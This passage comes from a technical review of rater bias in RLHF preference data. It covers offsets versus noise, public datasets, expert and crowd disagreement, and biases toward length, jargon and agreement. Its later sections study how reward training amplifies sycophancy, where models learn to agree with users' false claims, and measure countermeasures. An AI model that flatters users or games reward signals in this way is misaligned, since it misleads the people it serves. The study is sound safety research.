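1/2 + arcsin(q)/π

where q is again the share of a judgement's variance that comes from the offset. With s_e = 1, the rate is 56% for s_b = 0.5 and only 51.2% for s_b = 0.2. It would take more than 6,000 repeated judgements to put 51.2% two standard errors above 50%. A small pilot can therefore detect large offsets but not small ones.

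The test needs the rates of self-agreement and of agreement between raters for the same pairs. High self-agreement alone may come from large reward gaps, which make all raters consistent, and low agreement between raters may come from noise. A bias that all raters share raises both rates, so the difference between the rates reflects only the bias that varies from person to person.

### Repeated judgements

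Few studies of language-model responses ask people to judge the same pair twice. In one that does, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which examines chatbots that draw on stored details about their users, ten participants compared 75 of the same response pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% for choices they had first called "much better" and 58.6% for those they had called "slightly better", but with so few pairs this difference could be due to chance.

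The overall rate is close to the 67% in the example, but a rater with no offset who picks the better response 80% of the time would also repeat 68% of their choices, so the rate is not evidence of offsets. Ruling out this explanation would require other people's judgements of the same pairs, which the study lacks because each participant judged answers to their own questions. The sample is also small. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 77%.

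People can be much more consistent on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. All the repeat ratings were within one point of the originals. However, annotators can judge similarity without deciding which response is better, so this is only weak evidence about the stability of preferences.

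The clinician dataset from Lamparth and colleagues could support a better test because it includes repeat ratings of the same question by the same clinician. Eight clinicians produced 657 sets of ratings for 57 questions. Without repeats they could have produced only 456, so at least 201 sets must come from someone who had already rated that question. The patient's stated gender may have changed between the two ratings, but Lamparth and colleagues found no significant effect of gender on the ratings. Comparing these repeats with other clinicians' ratings of the same questions would show both how consistent clinicians are with themselves and how much they differ from one another.

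### What the public datasets contain

Without repeats, researchers have to look for habits that recur across many pairs, which requires rater identifiers. It also helps if several raters judge the same pairs. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset that has both. Annotators in five countries chose among four responses, some to preset prompts and some to prompts they wrote themselves. MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) describes in detail, has four labels for each of its 10,461 pairs, two from crowd workers and two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field.

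| Dataset | Raters | Judgements per rater | Overlap | Rater identifiers | Estimated spread of offsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 | about 1,470 on average | one rater per prompt | no | none |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 19 comparisons (median) | one rater per prompt | yes | leniency in ratings |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 67 comparisons (median) | at least ten raters for 2,582 prompts | yes | separate features |
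| MultiPref | 227 | about 184 on average | four raters per pair | yes | no overall estimate |
| Clinician dataset | 8 | about 82 questions on average | 11.5 sets of ratings per question | yes | none |

Lambert names HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference as the largest recent sets of human preferences released for models. Neither appears to have a published estimate of how much its raters' offsets vary. HelpSteer2 has three to five annotators per pair, and *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reported that they favoured different responses in 24% of pairs, excluding pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Noise and offsets could both cause this disagreement, and they cannot be separated using the public HelpSteer2 scores, which are averages without annotator identities, as Jha notes in *Whose Gold?* (2026). For the preference labels, Wang and colleagues averaged only the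 three most similar judgements, which also discards the judgements most likely to reveal a strong offset.

PRISM identifies its annotators, but they did not rate the same responses, since each participant held their own conversations with the models. Raj's estimates imply that leniency accounts for about 18% of the variance in ratings not explained by the reward model. Part of this may come from differences in prompts. Someone who asks harder questions gets worse answers, and if the reward model does not capture the drop in quality, that person's low ratings will look like strictness.

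The number of comparisons per person limits how precisely PRISM data can measure any one person's tastes. If the two responses in each comparison differ in one yes-or-no feature and are otherwise about equal, the standard error of a person's weight on that feature is about 0.46 in log-odds after 19 comparisons. With the 67 comparisons typical of Community Alignment, it is 0.24.

Offsets also cannot be detected if the compared responses hardly differ. Zhang and colleagues asked 21 language models everyday questions and sampled four responses at a time. On average, only 15% of these sets included a response that reflected traditional values. A rater with a strong, stable preference for such responses would rarely be able to express it. For Community Alignment, the researchers instead prompted one model to write several responses with diverse values, which raised the figure to 60% in their tests.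 A small spread of offsets in an ordinary dataset may therefore be due to similar responses rather than similar raters.

### Paragraphs or lists

The most direct estimates of how individual preferences vary come from Community Alignment. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look for features that distinguish the two responses in a pair, without deciding in advance what to look for. They turn each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtract one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then summarises the difference using 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A language model reads examples and describes each feature in words. For each feature, the researchers fit

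P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(-[α + β_a z + γℓ]))

Here z is the feature's value in standard deviations, ℓ is the difference in word count, and β_a is the weight that annotator a gives to the feature. The weights are normally distributed across annotators with standard deviation τ, which measures how much annotators disagree about the feature. For a pair with feature value z, the feature contributes an offset spread of s_b = τ|z|.

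Annotators disagreed most about the use of paragraphs instead of bulleted lists (τ = 0.42). The next largest τ was 0.22, for a preference for prose over an outline or template when someone asks for drafted text. Annotators disliked paragraphs on average, but an estimated 18% preferred them under the model. If the weights are normally distributed, this implies an average weight of about -0.38. The 18% depends on the assumed shape of the distribution and is not a count of people.

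These numbers imply rates of self-agreement. If a pair's other qualities leave the average annotator indifferent and the paragraph feature is one standard deviation from zero, annotators would repeat their own choice 52% of the time, while two different annotators would agree 50% of the time. At three standard deviations, self-agreement would be 62%. Values that large are plausible when the feature is active, because most features are inactive for most pairs. Even the most divisive feature therefore has a smaller effect than the offsets in the 67% example, although a rater's offsets on several features can add up.

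Movva and colleagues also checked whether an annotator's preference carries over to new conversations. They used up to 16 of a person's conversations to estimate how much weight that person gives to paragraphs, pulling the estimate towards the average, and then predicted the person's choices in the rest. This improved predictions by a small but statistically significant amount, at most 1.1% in AUC, which measures how well predictions separate the two possible choices. The improvement is evidence that the preference persists, since a preference that changed from one conversation to the next would not have improved predictions.

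Some of this persistence could still come from the prompts. A person who often asks for recipes may choose lists because they suit recipes, and would keep doing so in later conversations. Repeating the analysis on only the 2,582 shared prompts would help rule this out. The model also gives every annotator the same weight on length, so if answers with lists tend to be longer, differences in taste for length could appear as differences in taste for lists. Carelessness is a less likely explanation, because the dataset's creators trained the annotators, tested their attention and audited their written explanations.

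Formatting ranked first even though the dataset was designed to vary the values in its responses. The analysis covers only English conversations and excludes questions with objectively correct answers, so it does not show how much people differ in judging mathematics, code, or responses in other languages.

### Countries, values and demographic groups

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in total. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose one of four responses to each. Two responses represented opposite ends of a value dimension, such as traditional versus secular values, a third represented the middle, and the fourth was a language model's default answer. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of their choices, from 0 at one end to 1 at the other.

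Scores varied widely within every country, so knowing someone's nationality would not reveal which responses they prefer. But some of this variation would appear even if everyone had the same values. About seven of each person's 20 prompts concerned each of the two main dimensions. If everyone chose at random among the three purpose-written responses, about 95% of people would still score between 0.2 and 0.8. Researchers could test whether the differences are stable by checking whether a person's score on half of the prompts predicts their score on the other half.

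Demographic categories explained very little of the variation in leniency that Raj estimated on PRISM. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found features whose weight differs significantly between demographic groups, including groups defined by country, gender and politics. These results are compatible because, in a large dataset, a difference between group averages can be statistically clear and still be small compared with the differences within each group. The results also concern different things, since Raj's is about how generously people rate and Movva and colleagues' is about which features people like.

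### Experts and crowd workers

MultiPref lets researchers compare the preferences of experts and crowd workers between responses to the same prompts. Jha, an independent researcher, found that the two experts who compared a pair of responses gave different labels 50.1% of the time, counting a tie as a label. Random labels with roughly the dataset's shares of wins and ties would differ about 64% of the time. The prompt and responses therefore help predict an expert's label, but far from perfectly.

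Jha compared the two groups on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too. The groups named opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. In the older benchmark MT-Bench, its authors and hired experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items.

A reversal rate of 9.2% does not require a difference between experts and crowd workers. If all four raters came from one population and each independently picked the better response 76% of the time, the two pairs would reach opposite verdicts in about 16% of the cases where both pairs agree internally. A sharper test would regroup the labels so that each pair contains one expert and one crowd worker. If expertise matters, opposite verdicts should then be less common.

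The language models' win rates provide stronger evidence. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed the six models' win rates by between -2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If the models appear equally often, independent labeling errors would produce a standard deviation of at most about 1.2. Some of the shift is therefore probably persistent, although it could come from the particular people in each group rather than their expertise.

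The shift was too small to change the ranking of the six models, which was the same under both sets of labels in MultiPref and in MT-Bench. Jha cautions that the ranking held partly because the models were far apart. One pair in MultiPref was separated by only 0.8 points and had a 38% chance of swapping places. With ten models spread over the same range of win rates, the estimated chance that at least one would move is 86%.

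Two further results are harder to interpret. The expert and crowd majorities differed about as often when the two models were far apart in quality (51%) as when they were close (48%). If noise caused most of the disagreement, the majorities should differ less often as the reward gap grows. But the gap between two models' averages is a poor guide to the gap between two particular responses. Jha also found that three language-model judges agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The judges may share the crowd workers' tastes, or the expert labels may be noisier.

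### Clinicians

Professional training does not remove differences between raters. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate the same 360 responses to mental health prompts on eight factors, and made the raw ratings public. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings due to differences between responses, was between 0.087 and 0.295. By convention, values below 0.40 are poor.

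Much of the disagreement was consistent in direction. The average gap between psychiatrists reached 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Noise cannot explain a gap this large. Even if the difference between two psychiatrists' ratings of a single response had a standard deviation of 2, the average difference over 360 responses would have a standard error of only about 0.1. Different prompts cannot explain the gap either, because all three psychiatrists judged the same material.

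This is strong evidence of constant offsets, which would cancel if each psychiatrist compared two responses. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was -0.203 for one factor. Jafari and colleagues interpret this as structured disagreement worse than chance, but differences in leniency alone can produce a negative value. Two ratings of the same response always come from different psychiatrists, whereas the chance level also includes pairs of ratings by the same psychiatrist, which share that person's leniency. The negative value therefore doesn't show that the psychiatrists would rank the responses differently.

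Other results do suggest item-specific offsets. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm and least about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Uniform differences in leniency would produce the same gap for every topic, though ratings of harder cases may also be noisier. In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, another emphasised keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. Someone who puts safety first would probably also favour a directive response to a suicidal user when comparing two responses. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the study cannot measure self-agreement.

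Lamparth and colleagues' clinicians also disagreed, partly because the question writers deliberately gave each question several plausible answers. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from slightly below zero to 0.8 across questions, so the disagreement reflects the material as well as the raters. The rating form showed the answers in random order, started each slider at a random position, and required clinicians to move every slider, which makes default answers like those in the image-quality data less likely.

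The hierarchical Bradley–Terry model does not estimate how much the offsets and slopes vary in the wider population of clinicians. The spread of the fitted values depends partly on the penalty on unusual values, and hard limits confine the offset to between -3 and 3 and the slope to between 0.5 and 2. Eight people would also be too few for a precise estimate.

Indirect evidence suggests that the clinician terms capture real differences between clinicians. The answer that a question's author considered best always ranked among the top three of the five options when the terms were included, but ranked last at least once without them. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is not ideal, and the result does not show whether offsets or slopes made the difference.

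In some datasets, raters hardly differ. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports nine people's ratings of 300 language-model responses. The average correlation between two raters was 0.967, and the lowest was 0.939. Differences in leniency don't affect correlation, but they do lower absolute agreement, which the study reports as 0.996 for the nine-person average. That corresponds to about 0.97 for a single rater, so offsets of every kind, together with noise, can account for only about 3% to 4% of the variance in these ratings. Agreement this high is easier to reach when responses range from very good to very bad, so the same raters might differ more on similar responses.

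### Mistakes, subjective questions and different standards

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (2024), Yeh, Tao and colleagues tried to sort disagreements by their cause. They compared the labels in HH-RLHF with the scores of eight reward models trained on other data. All eight models contradicted the original label for 7% of pairs, and five to seven did so for another 19%. Because reward models can have biases of their own, the researchers also asked people to look at the pairs again.

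Yeh and colleagues drew 160 pairs, 40 from each of four levels of agreement between the eight models and the original label. Three annotators judged every pair and explained their choices. They could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad. Yeh and colleagues used the explanations to assign causes. The table shows the results for pairs where the majority of annotators joined all eight models in rejecting the original label, and for pairs where the annotators disagreed with one another.

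| Cause | Majority and all models reject the label | Annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling mistake | 64% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 37% |
| Both responses harmful | 9% | 0% |
| Both responses wrong or irrelevant | 9% | 4% |

Most of the labels that everyone else rejected were clear mistakes. In one example, a user asked for date ideas other than board games, and the original rater chose the response that suggested board games again. Such mistakes may be lapses of attention, which would make them noise. They explain almost none of the disagreement among the three annotators, who differed mainly in what they valued and how strict they were.

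A stable offset could underlie all three main causes of that disagreement. This is clearest when raters use different criteria, such as when one cares most about safety and another about helpfulness. Subjective questions can also lead to stable differences. If a traveller asks what to do in a city and one response suggests shopping and the other the zoo, a rater who loves zoos will favour the second every time, but a rater with no preference may choose at random. The ambiguity of the prompt therefore does not determine whether the resulting disagreement is bias or noise.

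Different thresholds matter less in ordinary comparisons, where annotators have to choose one response. As with the "both bad" votes on Arena, a strict and a lenient annotator might well pick the same response, so part of the 37% would probably disappear in a dataset without those extra options. Yeh and colleagues asked each annotator about a pair only once, so the explanations show which standard someone applied on that occasion, but not whether they would apply it again.

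## Biases that annotators share and their effect on trained models

Annotators can differ in their habits and still lean the same way on average. A rater's offset for a response may contain a part that most people share, a part common to everyone on the project, and a part that belongs to that rater alone. When developers pool R raters, the average offset is

(shared by most people) + (shared on this project) + (average of R individual parts)

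Only the last part shrinks as the project hires more people, and comparisons alone cannot separate the first two from true quality.

### Where a shared leaning comes from

Annotators share some biases. Ferrara and colleagues, for example, estimated the MultiPref annotators' shared preference for longer answers at 0.7 to 0.99 in log-odds. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* suggests two reasons why raters might favour an answer that agrees with a user's mistaken claim. The agreeing answer may seem more supportive, even to a rater who knows the claim is false, or the rater may believe the claim too. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when raters write their own prompts, because people who put a false claim in a prompt often believe it. The paper offers this only as a conjecture.

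Instructions can shift all annotators' judgements at once. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this with language-model judges. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge reward excessive agreement, and trained a small language model against rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed them. After 1,000 steps, the model trained with the emphasising rubrics agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. Values picked at random moved the rate in both directions, so the effect depends on which values the instructions stress. Human raters may follow a rubric less literally than language models do.

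Recruitment can also create a shared bias. Suppose formal prose has no extra value and raters worldwide have an average offset of zero for it, but raters in one country overvalue it by 0.4. A project that hires only in that country has a shared bias of 0.4. Hiring elsewhere would remove this bias, but not one that people have everywhere. Working conditions can create a shared bias too. In the image-quality study, the default left-hand button gave many unrelated annotators the same position offset.

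### Length, jargon and lists

A reward model may favour a feature that people do not. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having people and reward models judge the same pairs of responses. GPT-4o rewrote a response to add one feature, such as length or jargon, and then rewrote the result to remove it. The two rewrites formed a pair that differed mainly in that feature. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and their majority vote set the human preference. All four reward models were trained on the Skywork preference dataset.

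Averaged over five features, the presence of a feature had a correlation of -0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices, so people slightly tended to reject the altered responses and the models tended to choose them. The correlations differ greatly between features, as the table shows.

| Feature added | People chose the altered version | Reward models chose it |
|---|---|---|
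| Length | 34% | 60% |
| Jargon | 21% | 48% |
| List structure | about 90% | 90% |
| Agreement with the user | about 50% | somewhat less often than people |

The models therefore favored length and jargon more than people did, matched people on lists, and rewarded agreement slightly less often. For the fifth feature, vagueness, the models chose the vaguer version about 61% of the time, again well above the human rate. With about 90 usable pairs per feature, the human percentages have standard errors of roughly three to five points, too small to explain the gaps for length and jargon.

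The people who judged the rewrites had not labelled the training data, so the gap between -0.12 and +0.36 does not prove that the models exaggerated their training labels. To check, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 training pairs. When only one response used a list, it was the preferred response 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time, a small tilt that a reward model could have exaggerated. Exaggeration explains length less well, because the correlation between length and the training labels was close to the one in the rewriting test, where people mostly rejected the longer version.

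The 34% for length also seems to conflict with the MultiPref estimates, possibly because longer answers in ordinary data often contain more information, whereas these rewrites mostly added words. The participants also had to justify each choice in writing and could judge at most three pairs per study, so they may have noticed padding that a contractor halfway through a long shift would miss.

### Confident tone

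There is less evidence about confident tone. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the human choice from all the features together. Neither assertiveness nor any other feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. A rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to 0.24 in log-odds.

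This limit applies with truthfulness held fixed, as judged by GPT-4. If a confident falsehood convinced both GPT-4 and the rater, the regression would count the choice as a preference for truthfulness instead of tone. In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes preferred a convincingly written answer that confirmed a user's mistake to a correct one. That test doesn't isolate tone either, because it combined good writing with agreement. In the rewriting study, the feature closest to a confident tone is jargon, which can give an impression of expertise, and people mostly rejected it.

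### Agreement with the user

In the same regression, matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of the human choice. Raters also favored truthful responses. The 23 features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data, so the features seem to capture most of what was predictable.

But agreement is often the right response, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to score how far each response agreed with it, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. On 299 examples, the model's labels for whether a response agreed inappropriately matched the majority of three human labels 92% of the time. The table compares the chosen and rejected responses in three datasets.

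| Dataset | Chosen response agrees more | Equal | Chosen response agrees less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When two responses differed in agreeableness, annotators chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. These figures overstate the bias toward agreeableness if the more agreeable response was often better. When the user made a valid factual claim, annotators chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 14 to 15 percentage points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 4 in Community Alignment.

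Invalid claims about morality or personal relationships are a better test, and the results differ by dataset. The more agreeable response was favoured by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but the less agreeable one was favoured by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Arena voters write their own prompts, so the large margin there fits the conjecture about authorship. But the datasets also differ in their users, models and instructions. Comparing Community Alignment's preset prompts with those its annotators wrote would test the conjecture better.

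Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people's general liking for agreement is too weak and uneven to fully explain sycophantic models. They point to another route, in which raters correctly reward agreement with many valid claims and the reward model learns to reward agreement with invalid ones too. In that case the labels would be accurate, and the bias would come from how the reward model generalises.

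### Tracing bias to individual labels

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, try to find the labels responsible for a bias. They start with a small validation set of trusted comparisons. For each training label i, they estimate how the reward model's loss on that set would change if the label counted slightly more:

influence of label i = -∇L_val · H⁻¹∇ℓ_i

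Here ∇ℓ_i is the gradient of the loss on label i, which shows how the label pushes the model's parameters. H describes the curvature of the training loss and converts that push into a change in the parameters, and ∇L_val converts the change into a change in validation loss. A high positive influence means the label makes the model worse on the trusted comparisons. For a language model, H is far too large to invert directly, so Min and colleagues use an approximation and compress the gradients.

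They first tested the method on bias they had planted. In 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, they flipped 6.56% of labels to favour longer responses or, in a separate test, 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. The probability that a flipped label had a higher influence than an unflipped one was 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for other scoring methods and 0.5 for chance. At the same rate of false alarms, the method found more of the flipped labels than GPT-4o did, by 5.3 percentage points for length and 14.8 for sycophancy.

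They then applied the length version to the original labels and had people check the 100 labels with the highest influence. The checkers judged 47 of them wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random labels. But they also judged 38 of the flagged labels correct, so flipping all 100 automatically would introduce almost as many errors as it fixed.

The validation set determines what counts as bias. For length, Min and colleagues built it from comparisons in which the better response was concise, so the method looks for labels that conflict with a preference for concise responses. The set is an anchor, as defined earlier, so its labellers must not share the bias. It can be small, since 50 comparisons were enough, but it must resemble the training data. When the validation set came from HelpSteer2, the detection score for length fell from 0.80 to 0.62.

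Min and colleagues also used influence to correct a rater's weights in a simulation. An expert and a non-expert weighted correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity differently. Adjusting the non-expert's weights according to which of his labels helped or harmed predictions of the expert's choices raised the two raters' agreement by 15.8 percentage points. The simulated non-expert updated his weights perfectly, which real people would find harder.

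### Strain at work as a possible cause

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes a source of shared bias that could vary over time. It hypothesizes that raters under sustained stress, for example from repeatedly reading distressing material, come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. The paper presents no data on raters. The evidence of strain it cites comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and it is largely unknown whether preference raters work under similar conditions.

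If a fraction f of labels come from strained raters and strain raises the probability of choosing the validating response by δ, the pooled probability rises by fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a pooled probability of 50% rises to 53%, which raises the fitted reward gap by 0.12.

Shared conditions can also make raters' errors correlated. In the paper's example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the labels of any two raters in the same group have a correlation of 0.1. The labels from all 1,000 raters then carry only as much information as about 48 independent labels. Nobody has measured this correlation for preference raters.

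The most direct of the paper's five predictions is that raters' preference for validating responses grows with their exposure to distressing content. Testing it requires rater records that only the companies hold. The other predictions concern the finished models. For example, excessive validation should appear mainly in answers about trauma and loneliness, and hardly at all in answers to neutral questions.

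The audit plan uses 200 prompts in four categories and measures features such as how early validation appears and how often it outweighs practical advice. A proposed pilot would compare three training stages of the open model Tulu 3 8B. It would show whether the measurements are reliable and whether they distinguish emotional from neutral prompts, but not whether strained raters caused any difference. Testing for that cause would require rater records or an experiment in which people judge responses under different conditions.

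### How training enlarges a bias

Training a model on reward scores can turn a small bias into a large change in behaviour. Write t for the strength of the drift penalty in the objective that Stiennon and colleagues used. The response probabilities that maximise this objective are

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) exp(r_θ(x, y)/t) / Z

where Z makes them sum to one. Dividing the formula for y1 by the formula for y2 cancels Z:

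π*(y1|x)/π*(y2|x) = [π0(y1|x)/π0(y2|x)] × exp([r_θ(x, y1) - r_θ(x, y2)]/t)

A bias that adds g to the fitted gap multiplies the odds of y1 over y2 by exp(g/t). With g = 0.5, the factor is 148 at t = 0.1, as in the earlier DPO example, but only 2.7 at t = 0.5. Even g = 0.24, the upper limit on single-feature effects in Sharma and colleagues' regression, would give a factor of 11 at t = 0.1.

Suppose a model flatters the user in 1% of its answers, and the flattering answers are otherwise as good as the rest. With a bias of 0.5 in their favour, training to the optimum raises that share to 2.7% at t = 0.5 and to 60% at t = 0.1. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, so these figures show the changes it pushes towards and are not forecasts.

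A stronger penalty limits both the damage from bias and the benefit of training, because the bias and the true reward gap are both divided by t. It cannot correct a reversed ranking. If y1 is better by 0.3 and bias favours y2 by 0.5, training moves towards y2 at every t.

This can happen even when raters share no bias. If the offsets for a pair average zero in the wider population and have a spread of s_b, the average offset in a random pool of R raters is typically about s_b/√R in size. The next table shows the effect of this average offset for s_b = 1, assuming each rater contributes equally and the reward model learns the average offset in full.

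| Raters in the pool | Typical average offset | Factor at t = 0.5 | Factor at t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 1.9 | 24 |
| 40 | 0.16 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The direction of this leftover offset is random, so a second pool might favour the other response. Most measured spreads are smaller than 1. In Community Alignment, the preference for paragraphs over lists had a spread of 0.42, so a pool of 40 people would typically produce a factor of about 1.9 at t = 0.1. Correlation between raters makes the leftover offset larger: with the correlation in the strain example, the average offset of 1,000 raters would have a typical size of 0.14 instead of 0.03.

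### When training increases sycophancy

The odds formula compares two responses, but a model can agree with a user or correct them in many different ways. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* extends the analysis to whole groups of responses. For a prompt that contains a false claim, let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with it. Let m1 be the average of exp(r_θ/t) over the agreeing answers and m0 the same average over the correcting ones. At the optimum, the share of agreeing answers becomes

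p m1 / [p m1 + (1 - p) m0]

so agreement increases exactly when m1 is larger than m0. The paper notes that the change is small when the starting model almost always corrects the claim, although the flattery example shows that a small t can overcome this.

When t is large, training increases the share of whichever group has the higher average reward, but when t is small, a few very high rewards can determine which group gains. Suppose half the answers agree, and all of those score 1. Of the correcting answers, 90% score 0 and 10% score 3, for an average of 0.3. At t = 2, training raises the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 55%. At t = 0.5, the few corrections that score 3 outweigh all the other answers, and the share of agreeing answers falls to 15%.

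The paper then relates the average reward gap to the raters' choices. For every pairing of an agreeing answer with a correcting one, it converts the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer into log-odds, then averages the results. If a Bradley–Terry model fits the choices exactly, this average equals the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. Raters can therefore favour agreement in most comparisons without creating a positive gap. For example, if 90% of the agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons with corrections and the other 10% win only 1%, agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is 0.09 lower.

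A bias towards agreement also does not cancel out when the dataset contains users on both sides of a dispute. It favours responses that take each user's side, so the reward model can learn to reward agreement with any user.

To measure the gap in practice, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons scored the answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and the correcting answers scored higher on the rest. The language model had different instructions for the two groups of answers, so differences in style may account for part of the gap. The test also does not show whether the human labels or the reward models' own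 errors caused the gap.

The gap predicted how optimisation would change sycophancy. The researchers had a model write N answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on those where correction had. Sharma and colleagues had also found that stronger optimisation against the reward model behind Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

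### Measured effects of countermeasures

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is t log(m1/m0), or zero if m1 is no larger than m0. In the example at t = 2, the penalty is 0.40 and returns the share of agreeing answers to 50%. The paper did not test this formula, but it cites a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy when a reward model chose among several answers. The correction requires a detector that recognises both false claims and agreement with them, and training may teach the model to exploit the detector's mistakes.

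Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler remedy. They placed the conversation inside a dialogue in which the user explicitly asks for truthful answers, then used the Claude 2 reward model to score the responses. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses this way gave more truthful answers than choosing by the model's scores without the added dialogue. The reward model could evidently favour truthful answers more strongly than it did by default.

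Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the training data instead. They took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected response, and trained the reward models further on these pairs. The models' average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general reward model benchmark barely changed. The results, in percentage points, varied by feature.

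| Feature | Change in how often models chose it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | -29.8 | -22.7 | -36.0 to -9.4 |
| Jargon | -25.8 | -17.0 | -31.1 to -2.9 |
| Length | -15.2 | -3.4 | -17.8 to 11.0 |
| Agreement with the user | -7.9 | +3.8 | -11.0 to 18.7 |
| List structure | -10.0 | +4.7 | -5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from zero. For length, the models chose the padded version less often but did not become clearly better at predicting which version people would choose. The reward models already favoured agreement less often than people did, so training them against it widened the gap. But if people's liking for agreement is itself a shared bias, the change may have moved the models closer to the correct answer.
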